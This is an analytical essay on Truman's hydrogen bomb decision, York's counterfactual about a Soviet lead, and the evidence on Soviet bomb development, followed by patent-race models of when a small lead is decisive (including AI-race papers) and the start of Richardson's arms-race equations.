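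The Soviets might not have gained much by getting the hydrogen bomb first. The United States had won few concessions from them when it alone had atomic bombs, and they would have been trying to intimidate a country with well over a hundred. But they had a large army within reach of Western Europe, and European governments that lost faith in American protection might have given way without a fight.

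Lilienthal thought the American public already valued atomic weapons far too highly, as a cheap solution to the problems of military security and communism. He thought starting on the superbomb would encourage this mistake. Conant had a similar worry, according to Bundy, and wanted conscription and stronger conventional forces instead. The committee's majority expected the superbomb to damage America's standing abroad, because people everywhere would see it as an intolerable threat to the human race.

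Both camps were guessing about public opinion and offered little evidence. Voicing the fear could also help make it come true. If American leaders told their allies that any country without the superbomb was helpless, the allies would have more reason to despair when the Soviets tested one.

### Soviet progress and Soviet intentions

How soon the Soviets might succeed was also a matter of guesswork, as the estimates from late 1949 show.

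| Source | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee | Better than even chance within five years | By no means certain within ten years (majority annex) |
| Lilienthal, for the commissioners | Probably three years at least | Probably about as long as the Americans would need |
| McMahon | Possibly early 1952 | Possibly within three years, two, or even less |
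| Strauss | About two years | Possibly well along already |
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955, or August 1953 if a less powerful design counts |

McMahon and Strauss were too alarmed about Soviet science, though the majority was too relaxed about it. McMahon had good reason to worry, because the Soviets had tested their atomic bomb three years before the government expected it. He thought it reckless to assume again that they would be slow. He also reasoned that if they could not match American production of fission bombs, their logical course was to get ahead in fusion.

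Opinions about Soviet intentions were less well founded. Dean called an aggressive Soviet war "a strong possibility". Strauss argued that "a government of atheists" would not give up a weapon on moral grounds. Yet when the CIA tried to estimate how the Soviet atomic bomb affected the chance of war, it found that American intelligence agencies disagreed widely about what the Soviet Union wanted.

The majority hoped that American restraint would set an example. Secretary of State Dean Acheson discussed this with Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why Stalin would follow the example. Bundy, who admired Oppenheimer, concedes that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason for the hope.

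Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have persuaded Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the Soviet bomb project, to stop developing it. He said they already understood what the weapon could do, and would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness or stupidity.

Soviet work had begun well before Truman's decision. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, the physicist Igor Tamm received orders in June 1948 to help study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and he brought his former student Sakharov into the group. American restraint in 1949 would therefore have had to stop a programme already under way. Sakharov was a young physicist outside Stalin's councils, so he was giving an informed opinion, not describing a decision he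 had witnessed. His argument is strongest against the majority's proposal that the United States stop and ask for nothing in return. It is less useful for judging how Stalin would have answered an offer of a ban that each side could check.

### Truman's decision

The Atomic Energy Commission voted three to two against developing the superbomb for the time being, with Lilienthal, Smyth and Sumner Pike in the majority. Dean and Strauss dissented, but both were willing to approach Moscow secretly about international control first, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Truman then asked Acheson, Lilienthal and the Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson, to advise him.

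Johnson and Lilienthal disagreed so sharply that their first meeting went badly, and Acheson negotiated with each of them separately. By 19 January Truman had decided that the Joint Chiefs' position made good sense. News of the debate was leaking, and he wanted to act before public argument forced him to. McMahon had also hinted that Congress might react badly if he refused.

The three men brought their recommendation to Truman on 31 January, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He did not read the supporting analysis. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?", everyone nodded, and he said that in that case the United States had no choice. To draw that conclusion from the Soviets' ability to build the bomb, Truman also had to assume that coming second would be disastrous, which the General Advisory Committee had denied.

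Truman's formal decision was cautious. Truman (1950) instructed Lilienthal to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and speed of the work to the commission and the Department of Defense. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) told the public only that the commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. The same day he ordered the review of strategy that became NSC 68. The recommendation that led to this review raised the question of whether a feasibility study would prejudge the decision to build the bomb. Acheson expected that it would, since a successful test would create strong pressure to make weapons. In early March, before the review was finished, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

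### The ban nobody proposed

Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the options in front of him. A president who had refused to build the superbomb would have suffered terrible political damage if the Soviets had then tested one, even if York is right that the United States would have had time to catch up. But Bundy complains that Truman never heard of a third option, which the Fermi–Rabi annex had come close to proposing.

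The option was a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Each side could have continued its theoretical work, but neither would have set off a fusion explosion large enough for the other to detect in the atmosphere. The ban relied on two technical premises the commissioners had agreed on: nobody could be sure that a superbomb worked without exploding one, and the United States expected to detect the first Soviet explosion. The ban therefore needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, which Moscow had always refused to accept. McMahon had dismissed a pledge without inspection as "a mere paper pledge", but that objection is much weaker if the other side could detect a violation.

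A ban would still have had weaknesses. Negotiators would have had to decide whether it covered the booster, which burned a small amount of fusion fuel and which the General Advisory Committee wanted to test in 1951. Either side could have prepared a design in secret, tested it when it chose and begun production with a head start. And if McMahon was right that fusion was the Soviets' best hope of overcoming the American lead in fission bombs, Stalin had a good reason to refuse. Bundy claims only that the attempt was worth making, not that Stalin would have agreed.

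He gives several reasons why nobody tried. Secrecy kept the circle of advisers small and ill-informed. George Kennan, the State Department's senior policy planner, took part in the debate without knowing how many atomic bombs his country had. The staff who worked for Acheson's committee stuck to the agendas of their own agencies, and nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to develop their idea. Oppenheimer understood it but warned Kennan that any plan less strict than the American proposal of 1946, which the Soviets had rejected, would cause too much dispute within the government to be ready in time. And in the winter of 1949–50, after the Berlin blockade and the communist victory in China, few officials wanted to bargain with Stalin about anything.

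The idea came up again in 1952, shortly before the first American test. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the CIA and Vannevar Bush, who had organized American science during the war, among the consultants present that May. The panel wanted to postpone the test. Bush believed that a true hydrogen explosion would end the last chance to prevent such weapons, because a test ban could work only while nobody had shown that they were possible. Bundy's later regret is partly that of a participant, since he was involved in the panel's work and enclosed the minutes of its June meeting with the *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (1952).

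Postponing the test in 1952 would have been a harder choice than a ban in 1949. The United States now had a design it expected to work and a test date of 1 November, three days before a presidential election. A delay of a few months would have given up part of a lead whose length nobody in Washington knew, though it would not have disarmed the country, since the first usable bombs would come 18 months after the test. Bush took the proposal to postpone to Acheson, who thought the programme had too much technical and political momentum to stop. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement. When someone suggested waiting until after the election, for reasons unrelated to an agreement, he objected to letting politics affect national security. The test went ahead on schedule, with a yield of about ten megatons.

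## What if the Soviet Union had built the hydrogen bomb first?

The officials who argued over the superbomb in 1949 could only guess what a Soviet lead would bring. Twenty-five years later Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to work it out from the record of the tests. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* he supposed that the United States had followed the General Advisory Committee's advice and given up the superbomb while the Soviet Union went ahead. He concluded that the Americans would have finished a few months behind at worst, and that the delay would have made no difference. Russian documents that came to light in the 1990s make it possible to check several of his assumptions.

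### The order of the tests

| Date | Test | Type | Yield | Whole months after Mike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | Mike (United States) | Superbomb, too bulky to deliver | 10 megatons | 0 |
| 16 November 1952 | King (United States) | Large bomb using fission alone | 500 kilotons | 0 |
| 12 August 1953 | "Layer cake" (Soviet Union) | Fission bomb with some fusion fuel | 400 kilotons | 9 |
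| 1 March 1954 | Bravo (United States) | Superbomb, adaptable for aircraft | 15 megatons | 16 |
| 22 November 1955 | First Soviet superbomb | Superbomb, dropped from an aircraft | About 1.5 megatons | 36 |

The last yield is low because, according to *Sakharov's turning point* (2014), the Soviets set off a bomb designed for three megatons at half strength, partly to limit the fallout.

Mike, Bravo and the Soviet bomb of 1955 all used a two-stage design, which Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had worked out for the Americans in early 1951. Radiation from a fission bomb compresses and ignites a separate charge of fusion fuel, and a larger charge gives a larger explosion. The layer cake had a single stage, and its designers never managed to scale it up very far.

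The American lead was just over three years, counting from Mike to the Soviet superbomb. But Mike was an experimental device that no aircraft could have carried. Counting from Bravo, which York considered readily adaptable to a bomber, the lead was a little under 21 months. The Soviets were the first to drop a superbomb from the air. In *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (1997), German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons designer who worked from the archives, dates the first American drop to 21 May 1956, six months after the Soviet one.

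The shortest estimate of the American lead is nine months, from the Mike test to the Soviet layer cake test. Herman Wolk, a retired Air Force historian, cites it in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009) as evidence of how much Truman's decision mattered. But Mike was about 25 times as powerful as the layer cake, so the two are not comparable. The layer cake's American counterpart was King, which needed no fusion and which the United States had tested nearly nine months before the layer cake.

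### York's alternative worlds

York imagined two worlds in which the United States renounces the superbomb but keeps improving its fission bombs and working on the fusion-assisted booster. In both, the Soviets test the layer cake in August 1953, as they really did. York thought this would not have affected the balance of terror, because the Americans would already have had King. He thought they might even have had it before November 1952, since the timing of that test series depended on the much more complicated Mike.

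American monitors would still have seen at once that the layer cake explosion was partly thermonuclear, and York was sure that Washington would then have started a very large programme of its own. If that programme had taken as long as the real one, it would have produced a device like Mike in April 1956. York thought September 1955 was possible, because theoretical work would have continued in the meantime, the booster tests would have supplied data, and computers had improved greatly since 1950.

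The two worlds differ only in when the Soviets get their superbomb.

| World | Soviet superbomb | American superbomb | Lead in time between first tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | November 1955 | November 1952 | United States, 36 months |
| "Most probable" | 1957 or 1958 | September 1955 to April 1956 | United States, roughly 9 to 39 months |
| "Worst plausible" | November 1955 | September 1955 to April 1956 | Anything from United States by 2 months to Soviet Union by 5 |

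York preferred the later Soviet date because the Soviets had in reality learned from the American Mike test that a much better design existed, and may have learned something about that design from the fallout. Without an American test, they would have had neither the stimulus nor the information.

York also described a happier possibility. If the Americans had held back, the key ideas might have gone undiscovered until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and those two took arms control more seriously than their predecessors had. He gave this much less than an even chance, but thought the possible benefit was worth some small risk.

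### From a test to a usable force

York thought that five months would not have mattered, because several years usually pass between a successful prototype and a large number of weapons, production capacity would have counted for more than the date of the first test, and the United States had enough fission bombs to deter an attack anyway.

American experience partly supports the first of these. Mike used liquid fuel that had to stay extremely cold, and a practical bomb needed a solid fuel made with a rare form of lithium. The United States began building a plant to produce this lithium only in May 1952, and Goncharov says it did not have the minimum quantity it needed until the spring of 1954. So about a year and a half passed between Mike and the first practical weapons, and a large force took longer.

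The Soviets did not face the same delay. They had ordered lithium production in 1950 for the layer cake, which they had built as a bomb that an aircraft could carry. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, they had everything they needed to make a deliverable weapon by the time they found the two-stage design. They dropped the first one from a bomber and in 1956 tested versions with materials better suited to mass production.

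This weakens York's argument about the five months. Suppose the Soviets had dropped their superbomb in November 1955 and the Americans had tested the bulky Mike device in April 1956, then needed another 18 months to make a usable weapon. The Soviet lead would have been five months in first tests but could have been close to two years in usable bombs. The Americans could have avoided most of that delay by starting a lithium plant as soon as they detected the layer cake. The real plant took 22 months from the start of construction to produce a minimum stock, so a plant begun in August 1953 would have done so by about June 1955. York's conclusion therefore holds only if Washington prepares for production before it has a working design, which it did not do in reality.

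His argument about fission bombs is much stronger. By the cube-root rule for blast radius, a three-megaton superbomb would destroy about 6^(2/3), or 3.3, times the area that King would. Three or four bombs like King could therefore destroy about as much area as one Soviet superbomb, though they would use a good deal of fissile material. The United States also had plenty of ordinary fission bombs. It had more than a thousand nuclear bombs by 1953, while NSC 68 had projected that the Soviets would have about 200 by 1954. Even with a two-year lead in usable superbombs, Moscow would have had to find and destroy nearly all of the American arsenal before it could attack safely.

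A superbomb would have been hard to deliver in any case. The dissertation *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms* quotes one early estimate of a warhead weighing 30,000 pounds and measuring 30 feet by 16, and reports that American planners feared the crew dropping such a bomb could not escape the blast. Some of them proposed pilotless bombers. These problems eased as the bombs got smaller, but in late 1949, when McMahon and his allies were worrying about a Soviet superbomb, the US Air Force did not know how to deliver one.

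### When the Soviets started

The historical record complicates York's assumption that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and carried on exactly as before. Goncharov traces Soviet interest to September 1945, when the physicist Yakov Frenkel suggested using the heat of an atomic explosion to fuse light elements. Intelligence reports about American work on a superbomb were already arriving, and a small group began theoretical studies in June 1946. In 1948, after the spy Klaus Fuchs passed on papers about the American project, the Soviet government enlisted more physicists.

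But this research only examined whether a bomb was possible. By mid-1949 officials had drafted recommendations for a proper programme, but Goncharov says the leadership put off any decision until Truman made his announcement on 31 January 1950. A top committee took up the subject within four days. On 26 February the government ordered the construction of a layer cake that would yield one megaton and weigh no more than five tons.

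The timing suggests that Truman's public statement prompted the order. Stalin might have acted without it, and Sakharov was certain that he would have. Still, York's worst plausible world has the Soviets working as fast as they did historically, even though it removes one of their reasons for hurrying. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), finds that Fuchs's reports, Truman's decision, and the Mike and Bravo tests each made the Soviet effort more urgent.

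### Did Mike give the secret away?

The case that fallout from Mike helped the Soviets rests largely on the judgment of Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. He told Hirsch and Mathews (1990) in *The H-Bomb* that competent scientists could have examined the debris and concluded that the fusion fuel had been strongly compressed, which he called the key to the whole business. He would have expected them to need about three years after that, which is how long the Soviet superbomb took after Mike. If he was right, the Americans shortened their own lead by testing first. But Bethe said he could not prove it, and Hirsch and Mathews concede that they do not know whether the Soviets used the debris.

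Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish specialist in detecting nuclear tests, doubted that signs of compression in the debris would have been enough to reveal Teller and Ulam's method. In *The Radioactive Signature of the Hydrogen Bomb* (1991), he pointed out that anyone who studied the problem soon saw that the fuel must be compressed. Teller and Ulam had contributed a way to compress it. De Geer thought other traces in the debris could have pointed to their method.

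The Soviets seem to have had too little debris to find any of this out. A secret laboratory report by Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955), *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, describes the debris collection of March to June 1954 as the first comprehensive one. Soviet filters had caught material from Mike only in March 1953, four months after the explosion. That material measured about half a microcurie, and a thorough analysis needed about 50. Kurchatov's team later identified the 1954 tests as thermonuclear from an isotope that loses half its radioactivity every week or so. After four months, less than a hundred-thousandth of the isotope from Mike would have been left.

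Even the better samples of 1954 do not seem to have revealed the design. In a secret 1955 report, Kurchatov and colleagues concluded that Bravo and two other American superbombs resembled the Soviet layer cake, although the American bombs worked on a different principle. This report is better evidence than the recollections of Soviet veterans, who had an interest in denying that they copied anything. Holloway describes a bitter public argument in Russia, at the time of those recollections, over whether scientists or spies deserved the credit for Soviet weapons. The 1955 report was not written for the public. Holloway, having read Goncharov's evidence, also accepts that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike.

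York was probably wrong about the fallout, but he also argued that just knowing the Americans had succeeded would spur the Soviets on. This argument holds up well, though better for Bravo than for Mike. After Mike, Beria ordered his scientists to redouble their efforts on the layer cake, a different kind of bomb. Some of them had begun looking for a two-stage design in 1952, before Mike, and in January 1954 Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich sketched one that used hot gas to compress the fuel. According to Goncharov, they doubted it would work and had lost their enthusiasm.

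The size of the Bravo explosion convinced Soviet physicists that the Americans had found an effective method. They had already ruled out the alternatives, so they concluded that it had to be a two-stage design. Within weeks, in March or April 1954, they came up with the idea of using radiation.

Without the Bravo test, Soviet designers might have kept doubting for some time. A government order of November 1953 had committed them to an enlarged layer cake, which was a dead end, and the government did not shelve it until July 1955. York's most probable world, in which the Soviet superbomb is delayed until 1957 or 1958, therefore looks reasonable. But the designers had already sketched a two-stage bomb in January 1954, which is a reason to suspect that the delay would have been shorter than he thought.

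The secret could also spread through espionage. As Teller feared, Fuchs had told the Soviets about an early scheme for using radiation to compress fusion fuel. This helped them very little, because the scheme was part of a design that did not work and neither side yet understood what the idea was good for.

### Would the Americans have reacted as quickly as York assumed?

York's American dates are optimistic. Truman made his decision five months after the first Soviet atomic test and gave the all-out order a month later. Mike followed about 32 months after that order. York's date of April 1956 is about 32 months after the layer cake test, so it allows no time for debate in Washington. Five months of debate would have delayed the American superbomb until September 1956 and lengthened the Soviet lead in the worst plausible world to ten months.

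The other uncertainty is how long the Americans would have taken to find the design. Teller and Ulam described it in a report of March 1951, and the United States exploded Mike 20 months later. The Soviets also took about 20 months to go from design to test, from the spring of 1954 to November 1955. If a later American programme had also needed 20 months, it could have met York's dates only by finding the design between January and August 1954, five to twelve months after the layer cake. The real programme found it about 13 months after Truman's decision.

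The United States might easily have needed longer to find a workable design. Bethe wrote in 1952 that the design had come about "by a series of accidents". One was the choice of device for the George test in the spring of 1951. The device used radiation to heat and compress a small amount of fusion fuel, and Teller built on its design. George was a response to the Soviet atomic bomb, and a government that had renounced the superbomb might well have cancelled it. But Ulam's half of the invention came from his work on making fission bombs more efficient, which would have continued if the government had followed the General Advisory Committee's advice.

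In a more pessimistic scenario than York's, the Americans work out the design only after the Soviets test theirs in November 1955, by studying the debris. Bethe said the British did this, using fresh Soviet samples that the Americans gave them, and Britain tested its first hydrogen bombs in 1957. If the Americans had been no faster than the British, the Soviet lead would have been up to two years in first tests and somewhat longer in usable weapons.

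York understated the risk that the Soviets would build the hydrogen bomb first when he called it an "unlikely quirk of fate". But his final argument, which rests on the American fission stockpile, does not depend on the Americans catching up quickly, and a two-year Soviet lead would have been less than half as long as the American atomic monopoly.

### Losing face

York based his argument on dates and numbers of bombs. The superbomb's advocates had raised a more serious objection in 1949, that a Soviet first would do political damage whatever the military balance. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms* reports that the Joint Chiefs themselves, at least through 1949, saw the hydrogen bomb chiefly as a psychological weapon and part of a technological competition, and secondarily as a military weapon.

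Soviet leaders saw the political value too. On 8 August 1953, Premier Georgy Malenkov announced that the United States had lost its monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. The Nuclear Museum notes that the Soviets tested the layer cake four days later, so he was claiming a bomb they had not yet tested. Western confidence did not collapse after the announcement, and West Germany joined NATO less than two years later. But the Americans had already tested Mike, so Malenkov could claim only to have caught up.

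The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 is a closer parallel, because that time the Soviets were first. The United States launched its own satellite less than four months later, after an embarrassing failure on the launch pad in December. Many Americans took Sputnik as proof that their country had fallen behind in science and could soon be open to missile attack. Congress created a civilian space agency and funded science education, and the alarm strengthened the belief in a "missile gap".

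Abroad, the Soviets gained prestige but little else. In December 1957 the NATO governments agreed in principle to accept American missiles in Europe, a sign that they had not given up on American protection. Khrushchev tried to use his new standing in November 1958 by demanding that Western troops leave West Berlin within six months. The troops stayed, and no country left NATO.

Sputnik is only partial evidence. A satellite can't destroy a city, and in 1957 the United States already had hydrogen bombs and a large bomber force to reassure its allies. In York's worst plausible world, the United States would have had to reassure them with fission bombs alone, perhaps for a year or two. European governments within reach of the Soviet army might have found that less convincing, even if, judging by blast areas, they should not have. However, they had relied on only fission bombs since 1945.

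The political trouble in the United States would probably have been worse than after Sputnik. In York's scenario, an American president would have publicly renounced the superbomb and then watched Moscow test one, whereas nobody had decided on principle to let the Soviets launch the first satellite. The United States won the real race by three years, and the government still revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, after hearings in which his opposition to the Mike test counted against him. If the Soviets had won, the scientists who had advised restraint would have faced a much angrier country, and any later president would have found it very hard to take such advice again.

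## When does being slightly ahead settle a race in theory?

Economists have studied leads through the patent race, in which companies compete to make the same invention and the first to succeed gets the exclusive right to it. This is close to a pure winner-take-all race, because the runner-up has spent its money and may get nothing. In some models, a one-day head start is enough to make the other company give up.

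### Why the follower may quit at the start

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed how a slight lead can settle a race. In their simplest model, two companies do research at the same fixed speed, but one starts slightly earlier. A company's chance of making the discovery in the next month rises with the time it has already spent. The prize is big enough to repay one research programme but not two. In the only equilibrium without empty threats, the later company drops out immediately, however short the head start. Fudenberg and colleagues call this "ε-preemption", after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny quantity.

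The follower quits even if staying in would give it almost as good a chance of winning as the leader. In a simplified example, the prize is worth 100, and each company must pay 60 in instalments before a final draw that the leader has a 51 per cent chance of winning. If both stay to the end, the leader expects to lose 9 and the follower 11. But money already spent no longer affects the choice, so once each has only 50 left to pay, the leader expects to gain 1 by continuing even against a rival, while the follower expects to lose 1. At that point the leader will stay and the follower will quit. Both can foresee this from the start, so the leader has no reason to give way earlier and the follower has no reason to pay the first instalment. The leader carries on alone and makes 40.

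Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, let the competitors choose how much to spend at each turn, so either can speed up. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. But the winner need not be the competitor closer to the finish, because the result also depends on how much each one values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it turns money into progress. In an example from John Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), progress rises with the square root of spending and both sides are equally patient. A competitor that values the prize four times as highly as its rival can then win from up to twice as far away, because the nearer one knows it would be outspent and gives up.

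### Which assumptions matter

Fudenberg and colleagues point out that preemption is impossible when both companies would profit from racing to the end. If the prize in the example were worth 200, the follower's 49 per cent chance would be worth 98, and paying 60 for it would make sense. A bigger prize gives a slightly slower rival more reason to keep going, so the belief that the prize is enormous is hard to reconcile with the belief that a small lead will make the rival give up.

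The models also give the loser nothing, which doesn't fit most arms races. The Soviet Union lost the race to the atomic bomb in July 1945 but kept working on its own, because a bomb can deter an attack even if another state built one first.

A third assumption is that nobody can commit in advance to continuing. If the follower could bind itself to keep researching whatever happened, the leader would quit instead. Fudenberg and colleagues rule this out by allowing only threats that a company would actually carry out. That is reasonable for a company concerned with profit, but less so for a government that has staked its prestige on a programme.

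Finally, the follower must be unable to get ahead of the leader. In the simplest model, the follower might still win by luck, but it can never become the favourite because the leader always has more experience. Fudenberg and colleagues call getting ahead "leapfrogging" and show that preemption can fail when leapfrogging is possible.

### Hidden progress and lucky breaks

A follower can leapfrog the leader if the leader doesn't anticipate the move. In another of Fudenberg and colleagues' models, each company chooses in every period whether to stand still, take one step or sprint two steps, and learns its rival's choice only afterwards. Sprinting costs more than twice as much as taking one step. A company two or more steps behind drops out, but a company one step behind may still try to catch up.

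Suppose the patent is worth 10, a single step costs 0.5 and a sprint costs 2. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader always took the single step, the follower would sprint and draw level. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would give up and the leader would be wasting money. So both have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium the leader sprints 60 per cent of the time and the follower 30 per cent. The follower draws level only if it sprints and the leader doesn't, which happens 12 per cent of the time, and a coin toss then decides the winner. The leader therefore wins 94 per cent of the time. As the delay in seeing the rival's moves shrinks towards zero, the gap that a follower will try to close shrinks towards zero too, and any lead becomes decisive again.

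Real competitors often see much less than this. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) notes that a company may fall behind without knowing it, or keep going after its rival has silently quit. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two companies developing a dangerous technology such as AI. In the model, the longer a company can hide new capabilities, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

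But a lead can discourage rivals only if they know about it, so a leader may want to publicize its progress. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists scaring off cautious rivals among the reasons to do so. Publicity can backfire, though, by showing rivals that the invention is possible, as the American Bravo test did for Soviet bomb designers. Fudenberg and colleagues leave this effect out because the companies in their races know from the start that the invention is possible.

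Luck also lets a follower leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a two-stage race in which a company must make a preliminary discovery before it can work on the final one. A follower may stay in because it might make the preliminary discovery first, and the former leader may then quit instead.

### How much is one step worth?

Suppose that winning takes several breakthroughs, each equally likely to go to either side, and that nobody quits. If the leader needs one more and the rival needs two, the rival wins only by making both of the next two. The chance of that is one in four, so the leader wins 75 per cent of the time.

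More generally, if the leader needs n breakthroughs and the rival needs n + 1, the race ends within 2n breakthroughs, and the leader wins if it makes at least n of them. The leader's chance of winning is 1/2 + C(2n, n)/(2 × 4ⁿ), where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to split 2n breakthroughs evenly.

| Leader needs | Rival needs | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 69% |
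| 5 | 6 | 62% |
| 10 | 11 | 59% |
| 100 | 101 | 53% |

So a one-step lead counts for more near the finish, because the rival has fewer chances left to make it up.

Competitors also change how hard they work. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. In a similar model in Vickers's thesis, a leader who needs one breakthrough when the follower needs two works about one and a half times as hard, which raises its chance of winning from 75 per cent with equal effort to about 80 per cent. When the leader needs two and the follower three, Vickers's effort rates imply a chance of about 77 per cent, compared with 69 per cent with equal effort. The lead still helps more near the finish, but the difference is smaller than with equal effort. Preemption is weaker in this model because the follower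 slows down but doesn't quit.

Vickers also modelled a tug-of-war, in which the prize goes to whoever first gets a set number of stages ahead. He thought few economic competitions worked like this, but a race for a decisive strategic advantage arguably does, because winning depends on the gap between rivals rather than a fixed finishing line. A competitor one stage ahead has a two-thirds chance of completing the next stage first, and with a two-stage lead the chance is four-fifths. If winning takes a three-stage lead, a competitor one stage ahead wins about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent if the odds were equal at every stage.

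All these examples assume that past breakthroughs change the chances of later ones only through effort. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, tested a related assumption on 6.8 million solutions to problems in nine fields, including 385 AI tasks. They found that new records come in bursts separated by long periods without progress. The longer a field had gone without a record, the longer it was likely to wait for the next one.

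A burst of breakthroughs could make a lead more or less secure, depending on who makes them. Suppose that whoever made the last breakthrough has a 70 per cent chance of making the next, and that the leader needs one more to win while the rival needs two. If the leader made the last breakthrough, it wins 79 per cent of the time. If the rival made it, the leader wins only 51 per cent of the time, although it is just as far ahead. Yin and Wang's results show that records cluster, but not whether the same competitor tends to set several in a row. If others can quickly copy each advance, a burst may help every competitor.

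### Turning a lead into a chance of winning

A contest function leaves out the individual steps and turns a lead directly into a chance of winning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use the logistic form for two countries racing to build superintelligence:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

The leader's odds of winning are exp(Δ/σ) to one, where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty of the race, in the same units. Whether a lead is small therefore depends on how it compares with the uncertainty. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's chance of winning is about 0.52 if σ is 1, 0.73 if σ is 0.1, and nearly 1 if σ is 0.01.

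Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the same form for AI companies and measures the lead in time. In his main example, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against each rival by 2.5. Against two rivals who are level with each other, its chance of winning is 55 per cent, compared with a third when all three are level. By the same formula, a one-month head start would raise its chance to only 35 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, since Gan chose how strongly a lead affects the odds so that the companies in his model would devote half their computing power to research. He did not estimate the effect from past races.

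The logistic form gives a lead the same value however far away the finish is. To match the equal-odds example, σ has to be about 0.9 steps when the leader needs one more breakthrough and the rival two, 2.0 when they need five and six, and 2.8 when they need ten and eleven. The uncertainty therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of breakthroughs still to come. Using a single σ for a whole race will overstate the value of early leads or understate the value of late ones. If each advance also speeds up the next, early leads may count for more than these figures suggest.

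A tiny lead can be decisive when σ is very small, because the follower would almost certainly lose even if it tried as hard as the leader. It can also be decisive under preemption, where the follower might win if it kept competing but gives up because it can't expect to make a profit.

### The chance of winning and the size of the prize

The value of a lead is the amount it raises the chance of finishing first, multiplied by how much more first place is worth than second.

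Suppose that in one race σ is 1 and coming first is worth 1,000 more than coming second. A lead of 0.1 raises the leader's chance of winning from 50 to 52.5 per cent, so it is worth about 25. In another race σ is 0.01 and coming first is worth only 50 more. The same lead now makes victory almost certain, but it is still worth about 25. A small lead can therefore be worth the same whether it barely affects who suffers a terrible defeat or decides a race that doesn't matter much.

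Roussel and colleagues separate these quantities by giving the winner's advantage its own variable, which runs from zero, where the loser does as well as the winner, to one, where the winner takes everything. Their model also includes the risk that racing causes a catastrophe, because in it going faster reduces safety. Gan found that the speed at which companies race reveals only the size of the prize multiplied by how much a head start helps them win it. Companies or states might race hard for a huge prize even if a head start helps only slightly, so hard racing does not show that small leads are decisive.

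When McMahon warned about the superbomb, he mainly feared what the Soviets could do to the United States if they built it first. Patent-race models can't test that fear, because they take the value of winning as given. Even proof that the leader always wins would not show that the loser ends up at the winner's mercy.

### What would show which model fits?

Followers' spending is useful evidence of which theory fits a race. If preemption applies, a follower should stop spending soon after it learns that it is behind, and the leader should then slow down. If chance matters more, as Harris and Vickers describe, both sides should spend most when they are close and less as the gap widens, but neither should stop. A follower that keeps spending heavily when it is far behind may expect to overtake the leader, may not know how far behind it is, or may think second place is worth having. The Soviet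 Union kept working on the hydrogen bomb after the American Mike test, and the United States kept working on satellites after Sputnik, so simple preemption does not fit those races.

Estimating σ would require data on many similar races, including the gap well before the end and the eventual winner. If competitors with tiny leads nearly always won, σ would be small. Bostrom's six superpower races are too few, and his figures give the gap at the finish, when the winner is already known. The data would also have to show whether the followers kept trying. If they quit as soon as they fell behind, the leader would win every time, and even a fairly open race would look perfectly predictable.

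It would also help to know whether the same competitor tends to make several breakthroughs in a row and how long rivals take to copy them. Estimating the value of the prize requires separate evidence on whether runners-up later caught up, what they had to concede in the meantime, and whether the winner could stop them from finishing.

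## How does fear of falling behind drive arms races and war?

In the patent-race models, a competitor that falls behind slows down or gives up, but states that fall behind in armaments often speed up, because they fear losing much more than the money they have spent. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe this process in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. In his model, each state arms because the other is arming, and there is no finishing line or prize.

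### Richardson's equations

The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* give the model in its simplest form. If x and y are the levels of arms of states A and B, they change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The reaction coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state responds to its rival's arms, and the cost coefficients α and β measure how strongly the expense of its own arms limits its further arming. The terms g and h represent grievances, which are positive for a dissatisfied state and negative for a contented one.

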